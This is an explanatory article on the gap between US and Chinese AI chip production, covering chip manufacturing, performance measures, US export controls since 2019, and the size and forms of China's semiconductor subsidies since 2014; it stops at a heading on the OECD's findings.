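# The US-China gap in AI computing power and China's chip subsidies since 2014

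## What is a compute gap, and what goes into an AI chip?

The US-China compute gap is the difference in how much computing power American and Chinese organisations can make, buy and use for artificial intelligence (AI). China created a central state investment fund for chips in 2014 and has since spent heavily to build its own semiconductor industry. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Most measurements of the gap compare Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications group that designs the Ascend series. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2026 that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year.

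Compute is short for computing power, and its basic measure is operations per second. An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, and inference runs the finished model to answer queries. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, repeated so many times that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together.

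In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay in favor of keeping the US controls, Chris McGuire says the compute used for a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer needs about 74 times as much after three years. McGuire also says compute is the only part of AI in which the United States clearly leads, and that China is level or ahead in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity. Others would dispute parts of that assessment, but it helps explain why US policy concentrates on chips. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, has repeatedly said that access to compute is its biggest constraint.

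### Four different gaps

People use "the gap" for at least four quantities, and a figure for one often turns up as evidence about another.

Performance per chip measures a single device, while annual production of computing power is that performance multiplied by the number of devices made in a year. For 2026, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at about a quarter of Nvidia's in units, but each Huawei chip has roughly a seventh of the arithmetic performance on paper. Multiplied together, these figures put Huawei's output of computing power at about 1/25 of Nvidia's, a much wider gap than in unit counts alone.

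Installed stock is all the compute in use in a country at a given date. It builds up over years and includes imports, so China's stock can be far larger than the total its own factories have produced. McGuire says Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the export controls. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200.

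Market share is another measure, and it can move in the opposite direction from the others. Suppose Chinese buyers acquire 100 units of compute in a year, 80 from Nvidia and 20 from Huawei. Imports then stop, and Huawei raises its output to 30. Huawei's share of the Chinese market rises from 20% to 100%, while the compute that Chinese buyers acquire each year falls by 70%.

Comparing Nvidia with Huawei also only approximates a comparison of the two countries. McGuire estimates that the 2025 output of Google, which designs its own AI chips, equalled about 34% of Nvidia's. The same kind of estimate puts Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, at about 12% of Huawei's output. On those numbers, the Nvidia-Huawei comparison somewhat understates the American lead. "American" refers to the chips' designers, though, and the core of Nvidia's chips is made in Taiwan.

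### The parts of an AI chip

The word "chip" can mean a die, which is one piece of silicon, or the complete packaged device, which contains several dies. For counting purposes, an AI chip is the finished device. Confusing the two can make a production estimate wrong by a factor of five or more. McGuire reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000–300,000 chips, because it lacked the memory to go with them.

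An AI chip's logic dies do the arithmetic. A single die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more compute place several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two large logic dies.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic dies. It consists of ordinary memory dies (DRAM) stacked on top of one another to fit a lot of capacity into a small area. HBM holds the model's numbers and feeds them to the logic dies, which sit idle when data arrive late. Memory bandwidth, usually given in terabytes per second, is the speed of this transfer. Training needs a lot of both arithmetic and bandwidth. In inference, reading the user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer requires the chip to reread the model's numbers repeatedly, so bandwidth tends to limit how fast it can write.

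The logic and memory sit on the interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring and no computing function of its own. It links them through thousands of very short connections, which carry far more data than a circuit board's wiring could. The whole assembly is called the package. Blackwell's package holds its two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, and a fault in assembly can waste all of them.

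Different companies make these parts, and the two supply chains now overlap very little:

| Part | Nvidia's suppliers | Huawei's suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC (China); TSMC for many earlier chips |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT and XMC (China); Samsung and SK Hynix for earlier chips |
| Interposer and packaging | TSMC | Chinese packaging firms |

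The earlier suppliers in Huawei's column show why a count of its Ascend chips from 2023 and 2024 is a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean makers. TSMC had officially stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. In October 2024, according to a Taiwanese official quoted in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024), TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei, and stopped shipping to that customer. McGuire puts the total number of TSMC dies that reached Huawei at nearly three million over 2023 and 2024.

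### Process nodes, lithography and yield

A chip factory is called a fab. Fabs differ mainly in their process node, the generation of manufacturing technology they use, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The number of nanometres used to be a measurement but is now closer to a brand name. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area, so a die of the same size can do more arithmetic. The 3 nm process TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits about twice as many transistors into a square millimetre as SMIC's best process in mass production.

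Lithography accounts for much of that difference. A lithography machine projects light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, repeating this for each layer of the circuit. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind, and the most advanced of them use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and can print much finer lines in one pass. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of EUV machines, and the Dutch government does not allow it to sell them to China.

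DUV machines can still print fine features through multipatterning, which splits one layer's pattern across several exposures. This takes more machine time per wafer and adds chances for error. SMIC appears to have used it to make the 7 nm processor in Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone. *Balancing the Ledger*, an assessment of the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes former TSMC vice-president Burn Lin as expecting SMIC to reach 5 nm with the same equipment, though perhaps with lower yields and higher costs. SMIC has therefore been able to advance without EUV, but each further step is more expensive, and the number of working chips it produces depends on yield.

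Yield is the share of manufactured dies, or of finished packages, that work. Large dies suffer most, because a bigger area is more likely to contain a flaw. In the simplest model the yield is

Y = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example with a phone processor of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the size limit, would yield only 12%. The model is harsh, since it treats every defect as fatal, and designers in practice include spare circuits so that they can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest. The direction is right all the same: a fab that copes well with phone chips may still struggle to make large AI dies in quantity.

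### How to compare two chips

A chip's speed depends on the format of the numbers it processes. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but precise enough for many AI tasks. A chip built to use shorter formats typically does about twice as many operations per second each time the length halves. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, reaches 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOPS) at FP16 and 1,979 at FP8.

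AI chips' speeds should be compared at the same numerical precision. At FP8, Huawei's Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, reaches 1,000 TFLOPS, about half of the H100's 1,979. The Ascend reaches 2,000 TFLOPS at the lower FP4 precision, so comparing that figure with the H100's FP8 figure makes the two chips look equal.

Epoch AI compares chips using a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the computing power of one H100. It converts other chips to this unit by dividing their FP8 performance by 1,979 TFLOPS, so the Ascend 950 equals 0.51 H100e. Older chips such as the Ascend 910C have no built-in support for FP8, so Epoch AI divides their FP16 performance by 989 TFLOPS instead. It uses "dense" figures throughout because manufacturers often advertise higher speeds that a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the data.

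H100-equivalents describe performance on paper and leave out memory, networking and software, so they probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with around 80% on paper.

US regulators use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, sets out the formula in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

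TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula has a 2. TPP is therefore trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each input. The main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches at 600 trillion operations per second with 8-bit inputs or 300 trillion with 16-bit inputs. Multiplying by the bit length cancels most of the advantage of a shorter format, and if the formats still give different scores, the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the highest. The H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), more than three times the threshold.

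### US export controls from 2019 to 2024

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad. The first ones covered here applied only to Huawei, and those from 2022 onward apply to all of China.

- May 16, 2019: the Bureau, in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on its list of organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers now needed a licence to send Huawei anything that falls under US export rules, and the Bureau would normally refuse.

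- May 15, 2020: a new rule in the Federal Register (2020) reached fabs outside the United States. They needed a licence to make chips of Huawei's design for Huawei if essential equipment in the fab derived from listed US technology. Chips already in production could ship until September 14. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, then its second-largest customer, that same month, as Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) reported. In August the Bureau followed with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), which extended the rule to chips that other companies had designed, if Huawei was a party to the deal.

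- October 7, 2022: *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced licence requirements for sales to anyone in China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and certain chipmaking equipment. The Bureau's stated reasons were China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons design, and its use of AI for surveillance. The chip threshold sat at the level of Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020.

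- October 17, 2023: the Bureau announced a revision of both halves. The chip rule, in force from November 17, dropped a test based on the speed of a chip's connections to other chips, so slower links no longer exempted a powerful processor. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered more types of equipment.

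- December 2, 2024: with *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the Bureau announced the first controls on HBM. They apply to American memory and also to foreign memory that falls under US jurisdiction because of the technology behind it. The same package covered 24 further types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Companies had until December 31 to comply with some of the measures.

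## How does the Chinese state fund its chip industry?

China's present chip policy dates from June 2014, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a guideline for developing the industry. The state had included chips in its plans since 1956, but according to Tiffert's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, the state-led projects of 1990 to 2014 fell far short of their goals. The 2014 guideline, *国家集成电路产业发展推进纲要* from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), lists the industry's problems, starting with chip manufacturers' difficulty in raising money. It includes most of the instruments described below, at least in outline.

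### The targets of 2014 and 2015

The Guideline set goals for three dates:

- By 2015, annual sales of more than 350 billion yuan and mass production at 32/28 nm.
- By 2020, sales growth averaging more than 20% a year and mass production at 16/14 nm.
- By 2030, an advanced international level in the main parts of the supply chain, with a group of Chinese companies in the world's top tier.

The published Guideline contains no self-sufficiency rate or fund size, but later accounts often add such numbers. King & Spalding's *China Aggressively Targets Support for its Domestic Semiconductor Industry* (2016), a law firm's briefing, gives the aim as meeting 50% of Chinese chip consumption from domestic production by 2020. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US industry's lobby group, says the Guideline called for a $150 billion fund.

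The best-known target, 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2025, comes from Made in China 2025, the State Council's 2015 plan for upgrading manufacturing. Tiffert and the Semiconductor Industry Association both describe the target this way, but the plan's percentages cover more than chips. ISDP's *Made in China 2025*, a think-tank summary, gives the goal as raising "domestic content of core components and materials" to 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Those categories span all of manufacturing, and the bilingual text in the Trade Remedies Authority's *Made in China 2025* lists machine tools, rail equipment, aerospace and power generation among the fields covered.

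A technical roadmap issued by a state advisory committee in September 2015 gives separate figures for chips. According to CSET's translation, *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020), local output would meet 49% of Chinese demand in 2020 and 75% in 2030, up from 41% in 2015. But Tiffert puts production in China at only 15.1% of consumption in 2014. A gap that large suggests that the two sources count different things. The roadmap probably includes the revenue of chip designers and packaging firms as well as fabs. Whether China met "the 70% target" therefore depends heavily on the definition of local output.

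The Semiconductor Industry Association says that official references to Made in China 2025 disappeared after the United States opened a trade investigation in 2017, but that the policies continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* likewise treats the plan as one of a series that extends to the current 15th Five-Year Plan.

### Three rounds of the Big Fund

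The Guideline's main new instrument was a national investment fund, soon known as the Big Fund. It was meant to operate on market principles and invest mainly in chip manufacturing, with some money for design, packaging, equipment and materials.

The Big Fund buys shares in chip companies. A company that sells it a stake receives cash and owes no interest or repayment, but gives up part of its ownership. If the company does well, the fund can sell the stake at a profit and use the money again, which the state can't do with a grant. This is one reason the fund's size is a poor measure of subsidy.

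| Round | Registered capital | Investors | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund I (2014) | 138.7 billion yuan | Finance Ministry, state banks, state companies | Fabs, plus leading firms in the rest of the supply chain |
| Big Fund II (2019) | 204.1 billion yuan | Finance Ministry and other state investors | Fabs and memory, with more for equipment and materials |
| Big Fund III (2024) | 344 billion yuan | Finance Ministry, the largest state banks, local state investment firms | Equipment and materials, advanced packaging, AI chips |

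The three rounds add up to about 687 billion yuan, or $96 billion at 7.15 yuan to the dollar.

DIGITIMES reported in 2014 that the government intended to raise 120 billion yuan for Big Fund I, which ended up larger than planned. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), which draws on Chinese press reports, says the fund backed 75 projects at 23 companies. The companies included the fab operators SMIC and Hua Hong, the packaging firms JCET and Tongfu, the equipment maker NAURA and the flash-memory maker YMTC. The fund invested broadly, mainly to build capacity quickly.

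Big Fund II followed in 2019, the year the US first restricted supplies to Huawei. It put more emphasis than the first fund on the companies that supply fabs, but fabs remained the priority. Its largest investment, according to TrendForce, was $1.5 billion in SMIC.

Big Fund III, registered on May 24, 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024), is slightly larger than the first two rounds combined. Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024) reports, citing business records, that the fund's backers are 19 state-owned investors. The Finance Ministry holds the largest stake (Fortune, 2024).

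The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* (2024) highlights the addition of China's five biggest banks as shareholders in the new round. State banks also helped finance Big Fund I, but the large lenders now take a larger direct part. The new round runs for 15 years, to 2039. A central science and technology commission coordinates the fund's strategy, and a former industry-ministry official became its president. The Strategist links this tighter control to fraud and corruption in the earlier years.

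### Registered, committed and invested capital

*Semiconductors*, an overview by the German think tank MERICS, says China has "invested" more than 686 billion yuan through the Big Fund. That figure is the total registered capital of the fund's three rounds, not the amount it has invested.

A fund's registered capital is the amount its shareholders have agreed to pay in. Its committed capital is the money it has promised to particular companies or smaller funds, and its invested capital is what it has actually spent on shares. Payment can come years after a promise. For example, China Construction Bank pledged 21.5 billion yuan to Big Fund III, or 6.25% of the total, and has ten years from the fund's registration to pay it, according to the summary accompanying Caixin's report.

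In January 2025, Li's *China's Big Fund Phase 3* reported that Big Fund III had started with 160 billion yuan, less than half its registered capital. Much of this money appears to have gone first into sub-funds. TrendForce's *China's "Big Fund III" Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025) found in registry data that one of them, Guotou Jixin, has 71 billion yuan in capital, 99.9% of it from Big Fund III. Adding the sub-fund's capital to Big Fund III's would therefore count almost all of that 71 billion yuan twice.

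Big Fund III made its first publicly disclosed purchase in September 2025, 16 months after it was registered. Through Guotou Jixin, it committed up to 450 million yuan, about 0.13% of its registered capital, to Piotech Jianke, a maker of chip-stacking equipment. Piotech Jianke was valued at 2.5 billion yuan before the deal and planned to raise up to 1.04 billion yuan from all investors. If it raised the full amount, 450 million yuan would buy about 12.7% of the company.

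### Purchases, sales and new funds in 2025 and 2026

By August 2026, TrendForce had sorted Big Fund III's known investments into three groups, of which equipment and materials had attracted the most activity. This group includes Piotech Jianke, whose machines bond the stacked dies in high-bandwidth memory, and Nantong Crystal, which supplies lithography materials. Guotou Jixin took a 25% stake in Nantong Crystal, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Invested in Lithographic Material Related Company* (2025).

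Investment in advanced packaging and licensed chip designs had moved more slowly, with two disclosed deals: 300 million yuan for 31.58% of the design firm Tiansui Xinyuan, and an 18% stake in Anhui Juhe, which packages several dies together. The AI group includes TsingMicro, which designs chips that compute inside their memory, and YunSilicon, whose chips connect processors to one another.

TrendForce finds that Big Fund III has turned away from mature-node fabs and toward the parts of the supply chain where China depends most on foreign companies. The Strategist had earlier forecast that the fund would concentrate on large fabs. The deals whose size is public are each worth hundreds of millions of yuan, so most of the fund's 344 billion yuan is still uncalled, held in sub-funds, or invested in undisclosed deals.

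Big Fund I is selling shares. In November 2025 it planned to sell more than 3 billion yuan of shares in two companies, according to Wei's *China’s Big Fund Plans USD421 Million Sell-Off in Chip Firms Piotech, Yandong* (2025). Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) describes further sales in early 2026 as the start of an exit phase for the older rounds. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026) goes further, treating the sales as a sign that a decade of subsidies is ending. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with Big Fund III, which still has most of its term to run. The sales could also happen without an end to subsidies, since a fund that buys shares must eventually sell them to return money to its investors.

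In June 2026, SMIC issued 547 million new shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan, to five minority shareholders of its Beijing subsidiary in exchange for their 49% of that business. The Big Fund was one of the five and became SMIC's third-largest shareholder. The swap brought SMIC no new cash, although *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026) presents it as evidence that Beijing still relies on the fund to finance expansion. The fund had invested in the subsidiary earlier, and the swap turned that stake into shares of a listed company, which are much easier to sell.

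New investors joined on a smaller scale in 2026. In June, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) reported that a group of chip companies was launching a 3.91 billion yuan fund. In July, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* (Li, 2026) reported that China Life, a state-owned insurer, planned to put 4.999 billion yuan into a new 5 billion yuan chip fund. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) connects this plan with Beijing's call for "patient" capital, meaning money whose owners can wait many years for a return. The two funds together equal less than 3% of Big Fund III. They matter mainly because insurers hold very large long-term savings that the state could steer toward chips.

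### Provincial and city funds

The Guideline also encouraged local governments to set up their own chip funds. Many of these are "funds of funds", which invest in smaller funds alongside other investors. In January 2026, the Shanghai Municipal Government announced in *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) that three such city funds had selected 17 sub-funds, four for chips and the rest for AI and biomedicine. The city was to contribute 4.71 billion yuan of the combined 22.89 billion, so counting the full amount as city money would overstate its contribution almost five times.

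*The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (Ho, 2025) argues that foreign observers pay too much attention to the Big Fund and too little to local government support. Local officials' careers depend on how their economies perform, so provinces and cities try to build complete supply chains at home, even where another Chinese city already has a stronger company. Shenzhen, for example, is trying to develop fabs to rival those in Beijing and Shanghai. Ho acknowledges that this wastes money on weak firms, but argues that it also gives buyers several competing suppliers, pushes prices down and lets the strongest companies emerge, which the central government then tends to back.

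Tiffert notes that provinces and cities often preferred to fund foreign manufacturers such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC, because their technology was better and the investment safer. A subsidy for a fab in China can therefore raise the country's chip production without strengthening a Chinese chipmaker.

### Tax relief, grants, loans, land and electricity

China's tax relief for chip firms began before the Big Fund. The Guideline built on State Council policies from 2000 and 2011 and extended income-tax benefits to packaging, testing, materials and equipment firms. The ministries followed with detailed rules. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 527/2015* (2015) records one of them, a March 2015 corporate income tax notice that applied retroactively from January 2014. In 2020, another State Council policy offered conditional tax breaks to manufacturers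 at the more advanced nodes and to chip designers and software firms.

Income-tax relief is worth little to a company without profits, and new fabs often lose money for years, so exemptions from import duty help them sooner. The Guideline kept these exemptions for key components and raw materials, and for equipment that major state research projects needed and Chinese suppliers could not make. The 2020 policy improved the terms.

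Grants are direct payments, often for a particular research project or factory. The state receives no shares and expects no repayment, so the whole amount is a subsidy.

Loans are harder to assess. The Guideline told the Export-Import Bank to do more for chip companies, and encouraged China Development Bank and commercial lenders to keep increasing credit. Only the discount from the private lending rate counts as a subsidy. If a state bank lends 10 billion yuan at 2% and a private lender would have charged 5%, the subsidy is 300 million yuan a year. But nobody can observe what a private bank would have charged for a loan it didn't make, and for a risky new fab the rate might have been very high.

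Local governments can also provide free or discounted land and cheaper electricity and other utilities. This help seldom appears in a national budget, but it lowers a fab's costs every year. Tiffert cites a calculation that owning and running a new fab for ten years costs 37–50% more in the United States than in China, and that government incentives of all kinds account for as much as 40–70% of the difference. Chinese incentives would then be worth between 15% and 35% of the Chinese fab's ten-year cost.

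### Rules that create demand

Besides funding factories, the state tries to increase demand for domestic chips, because Chinese buyers may still prefer foreign chips that are faster or have better software. The Guideline already called for the government to buy "secure and reliable" hardware and software for major state-funded IT projects, which in practice favours domestic suppliers.

Rules for AI data centres are more specific. Several provinces and cities have published plans with targets for the share of domestic AI chips, which the Semiconductor Industry Association has collected:

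| Place | Date of plan | Target for domestic AI chips | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong | March 2024 | 70% by 2025 | Government purchasing |
| Beijing | April 2024 | 100% by 2027 | Subsidy for buying domestic AI chips |
| Tianjin | July 2024 | 60% by 2026 | General support package |
| Shanghai | March 2025 | 70% by 2027 | Subsidy for building data centres |

Other local governments have no numerical target but pay part of the cost of domestic AI chips. Guizhou subsidises companies that rent them, and Ningxia subsidises purchases. Chengdu's rental subsidy was still a draft in May 2025.

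The evidence for a national quota is weaker than the evidence for local targets, which comes from official documents. The Semiconductor Industry Association says central regulators told data centres in 2024 to use at least 50% domestic chips, but its source is a newspaper report from August 2025, not a published rule. Its account may still be right, but the association represents companies that lose sales to such policies, and it wrote to persuade US trade officials to act against them.

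What counts as "domestic" also remains unclear. If a Chinese company only has to design the chip, a Huawei processor with TSMC logic dies could qualify, but a rule based on where the key parts are made would exclude it. The association reports that the government is moving toward the stricter definition for public purchasing. Under a draft as of September 2025, domestic products would also get a 20% price preference. If officials deduct 20% from domestic bids when comparing them, a domestic product could cost up to 25% more than a foreign one without losing on price.

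### How the instruments combine at CXMT

CXMT, which makes the DRAM dies that go into high-bandwidth memory, has drawn on several kinds of state support. It was founded in 2016 in Hefei, in eastern China, and Ho counts it among the champions that local governments have nurtured. Big Fund II later acquired about 8.73% of the company, according to TrendForce. CXMT also does research under the state's major science and technology projects, according to its listing sponsor in the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上市保荐书* (2025). By 2025 it had three fabs in Hefei and Beijing.

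This backing helped CXMT keep expanding while it lost money. Its draft prospectus, in an English translation published online by saranormous, shows net losses of $1.3 billion in 2022, $2.7 billion in 2023, $1.2 billion in 2024 and about $0.6 billion in the first half of 2025. From the end of 2022 to mid-2025, its assets nearly doubled, from $20.4 billion to $40 billion.

CXMT's balance sheet roughly shows where the money came from. Liabilities, which include loans and unpaid bills, rose by $11.6 billion. Shareholders' equity rose by $8 billion even though losses had consumed about $4.5 billion, so investors must have added about $12.5 billion. Not all of it was public money. *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (王, 2026) credits industrial companies and financial institutions alongside state capital. According to the prospectus, CXMT has no controlling shareholder. These figures therefore show how much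 finance CXMT could obtain while it was losing money, only part of which was subsidy.

The next source of money was the stock market. The State Council's 2020 policy had promised chip companies faster reviews of share listings. CXMT filed in December 2025 to raise 29.5 billion yuan, and its application passed review on May 27, 2026. By then, a surge in memory prices had raised its profits. It earned 24.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and expected 50 to 57 billion for the first half. Even the low end of that forecast exceeds its total losses from 2022 to mid-2025. Income-tax relief could now apply to these large profits.

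## How large are the subsidies in total?

Published totals for China's chip subsidies range from under $2 billion for a single year to $322 billion for 2014–2022. Most of that spread comes from differences in what is counted. The highest totals are sums of money that the state has announced or put into investment funds. The lower ones are attempts to measure only the subsidy itself, meaning whatever a company gets beyond what private lenders and investors would have offered.

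The most quoted figure, $142 billion, comes from *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. The $322 billion figure appears in *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* (2023), a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, instead estimates subsidies from company accounts. In 2019 its *Measuring distortions in international markets* examined 21 large chip companies. In June 2026 it released new results from MAGIC, its database of subsidies to 525 manufacturers (OECD, 2026). The narrowest figure covers only direct payments, which the technology news site Tom's Hardware put at $1.75 billion for 2022 in *China poured nearly $2 billion into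 its own semiconductor industry last year*.

| Source | Amount | Period | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | $322 billion | 2014–2022 | Two national funds and a reported spending package | Adds up announcements |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | $142 billion | 2014–2023, plus money planned for Big Fund III | The Big Fund's three rounds and local chip funds | Adds up the funds' capital |
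| OECD, 2019 study | More than $50 billion | 2014–2018 | 21 chip companies worldwide, four of them Chinese | Grants, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap equity, from company accounts |
| OECD, MAGIC | Nearly 10% of revenue | 2021 and 2022 | Large Chinese chip companies | Grants, tax breaks and cheap loans, from company accounts |
| Tom's Hardware | $1.75 billion | 2022 | Chinese chip companies | Direct subsidies only |

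### What the $142 billion and the $322 billion contain

Varadarajan and colleagues describe the $142 billion as money "in equity funds" and break it down in their appendix. Big Fund I accounts for about $20 billion, Big Fund II for $32 billion, and at least 15 provincial and city funds for about $50 billion. The remaining $40 billion was Big Fund III's fundraising target at the time.

The total includes private money, because some of the local funds mix public and private capital. It may also count some local money twice, since investment companies owned by Beijing and Shanghai are among the Big Fund's shareholders. It leaves out grants, cheap loans, discounted land and all tax relief, including the ten-year income-tax exemption that China introduced for fabs at 28 nm and below. Using Big Fund III's eventual size of about $48 billion would bring the total to roughly $150 billion.

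Later writers have often misdescribed the $142 billion figure. In *The Power of Innovation*, a CSIS report on Chinese technology, Kennedy (2026) labels it in a chart as all "industrial policy spending" for 2014–2023. The report's text puts the Big Fund's own investments over a decade at more than $140 billion, but the fund's first two rounds totaled only about $52 billion, and the third was not created until 2024. A Tom's Hardware news story, *China spending 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*, then repeated the chart's description.

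The $322 billion has a bigger problem. The Congressional Research Service calls it "government outlays", which normally means money already paid, but a footnote shows that it is the sum of three announcements:

- $150 billion from 2014, when China launched its new chip policy.
- $29 billion for Big Fund II in 2019.
- $143 billion for a support package that Reuters reported in December 2022.

According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, central and provincial governments were to provide the $150 billion together. But the Big Fund started with $21 billion, according to the association's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021). The $143 billion is even less certain. The Congressional Research Service notes a January 2023 Bloomberg report that the plan might be on hold, although other reporting suggested new funds were already helping Chinese companies buy foreign equipment.

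If we drop the $143 billion and replace the $150 billion with the money that governments raised ($21 billion for Big Fund I and about $50 billion for the local funds), the total including Big Fund II is about $100 billion. Varadarajan and colleagues' figures give almost the same total if Big Fund III is excluded. So two estimates that appear $180 billion apart are based largely on the same pool of capital.

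Chinese companies' investment in fabs also gives reason to doubt that China had paid out $322 billion by 2023. Varadarajan and colleagues found that these companies had invested $63 billion in 73 fabs over the previous five years. The periods differ, and the state also supports designers and equipment makers, but payments five times as large as that fab investment would be hard to overlook.

### Support in the United States and elsewhere

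The $39 billion usually cited for the United States is also a partial count. It covers only the manufacturing grants in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip production in the United States. The whole act provides $52.7 billion, including money for research, training and defence. Companies that build chip factories can also claim a 25% tax credit. House Ways and Means Committee Republicans (2022), who wanted to spend the money on other tax breaks, put its cost at $24 billion.

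Together these come to about $77 billion, which makes China's $142 billion less than twice the American figure rather than 3.6 times. The $77 billion may be too low, because the cost of the tax credit rises with investment. Varadarajan and colleagues count more than $350 billion of private investment in American chip manufacturing, materials and equipment since 2020. If all of it qualified, which is unlikely, the credit alone would cost about $88 billion.

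The figures for other governments come from the same report and differ just as much in what they cover:

| Government | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| China | $142 billion | Capital of state-backed funds, raised or planned |
| South Korea | $55 billion | Expected tax relief |
| European Union | $47 billion | Public and private money the EU hopes to raise |
| United States | $39 billion | Manufacturing grants |
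| Japan | $17.5 billion | Grants |
| Taiwan | $16 billion | Tax relief over seven years |

The European entry is the least comparable. The Congressional Research Service found only $3.6 billion of committed funding for the Chips for Europe Initiative, a main part of the EU's plan. The rest depends largely on national governments and private investors.

Recent announcements also miss support that began long before 2014. A US government review cited by the Congressional Research Service found that Taiwan subsidises 50% of a fab's land costs and 45% of its construction and facility costs. In South Korea and Singapore, subsidies lower the cost of owning a fab by 25–30%. India has offered to pay half the cost of setting up a fab. Generous support for fabs is normal, but China supports a wider range of companies and provides more of its support through state shareholdings, which makes the subsidy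 harder to measure.

### How the OECD values cheap loans and cheap equity

For loans and share purchases, the OECD counts only the advantage over market terms, which it calls below-market finance. In the presentation *China’s semiconductor subsidies in comparative perspective*, OECD economists Sauvage and Steidl (2022) distinguish loans on better than market terms from state shareholdings that consistently earn less than private investors would demand.

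For a loan, the subsidy in a given year is

principal × (benchmark interest rate − actual interest rate).

For equity, meaning shares, it is

value of the state's stake × (return a private investor would require − actual return).

Suppose the state buys shares worth 100 in a new fab. Private investors would have wanted a return of 12% a year for the same risk, but the fab earns 4%. The subsidy that year is the eight-point shortfall, or 8. If nothing changes for five years, the subsidy adds up to 40. If the return then rises to 12%, the yearly subsidy falls to zero, and the state still owns its shares. The state loses the whole 100 only if the fab fails and the shares become worthless. Anyone who counts the full 100 as a subsidy on the day of purchase is therefore assuming that the fab will fail.

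The required return is a matter of judgement, and new fabs can lose money for years under private owners too. While the memory maker CXMT was losing money, for example, the formula would have shown a large subsidy on the state's stake. After CXMT's profits in 2026, the same shares may turn out to have been an excellent investment. The estimated subsidy can therefore differ greatly depending on whether the calculation covers five years or fifteen.

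### What the OECD found

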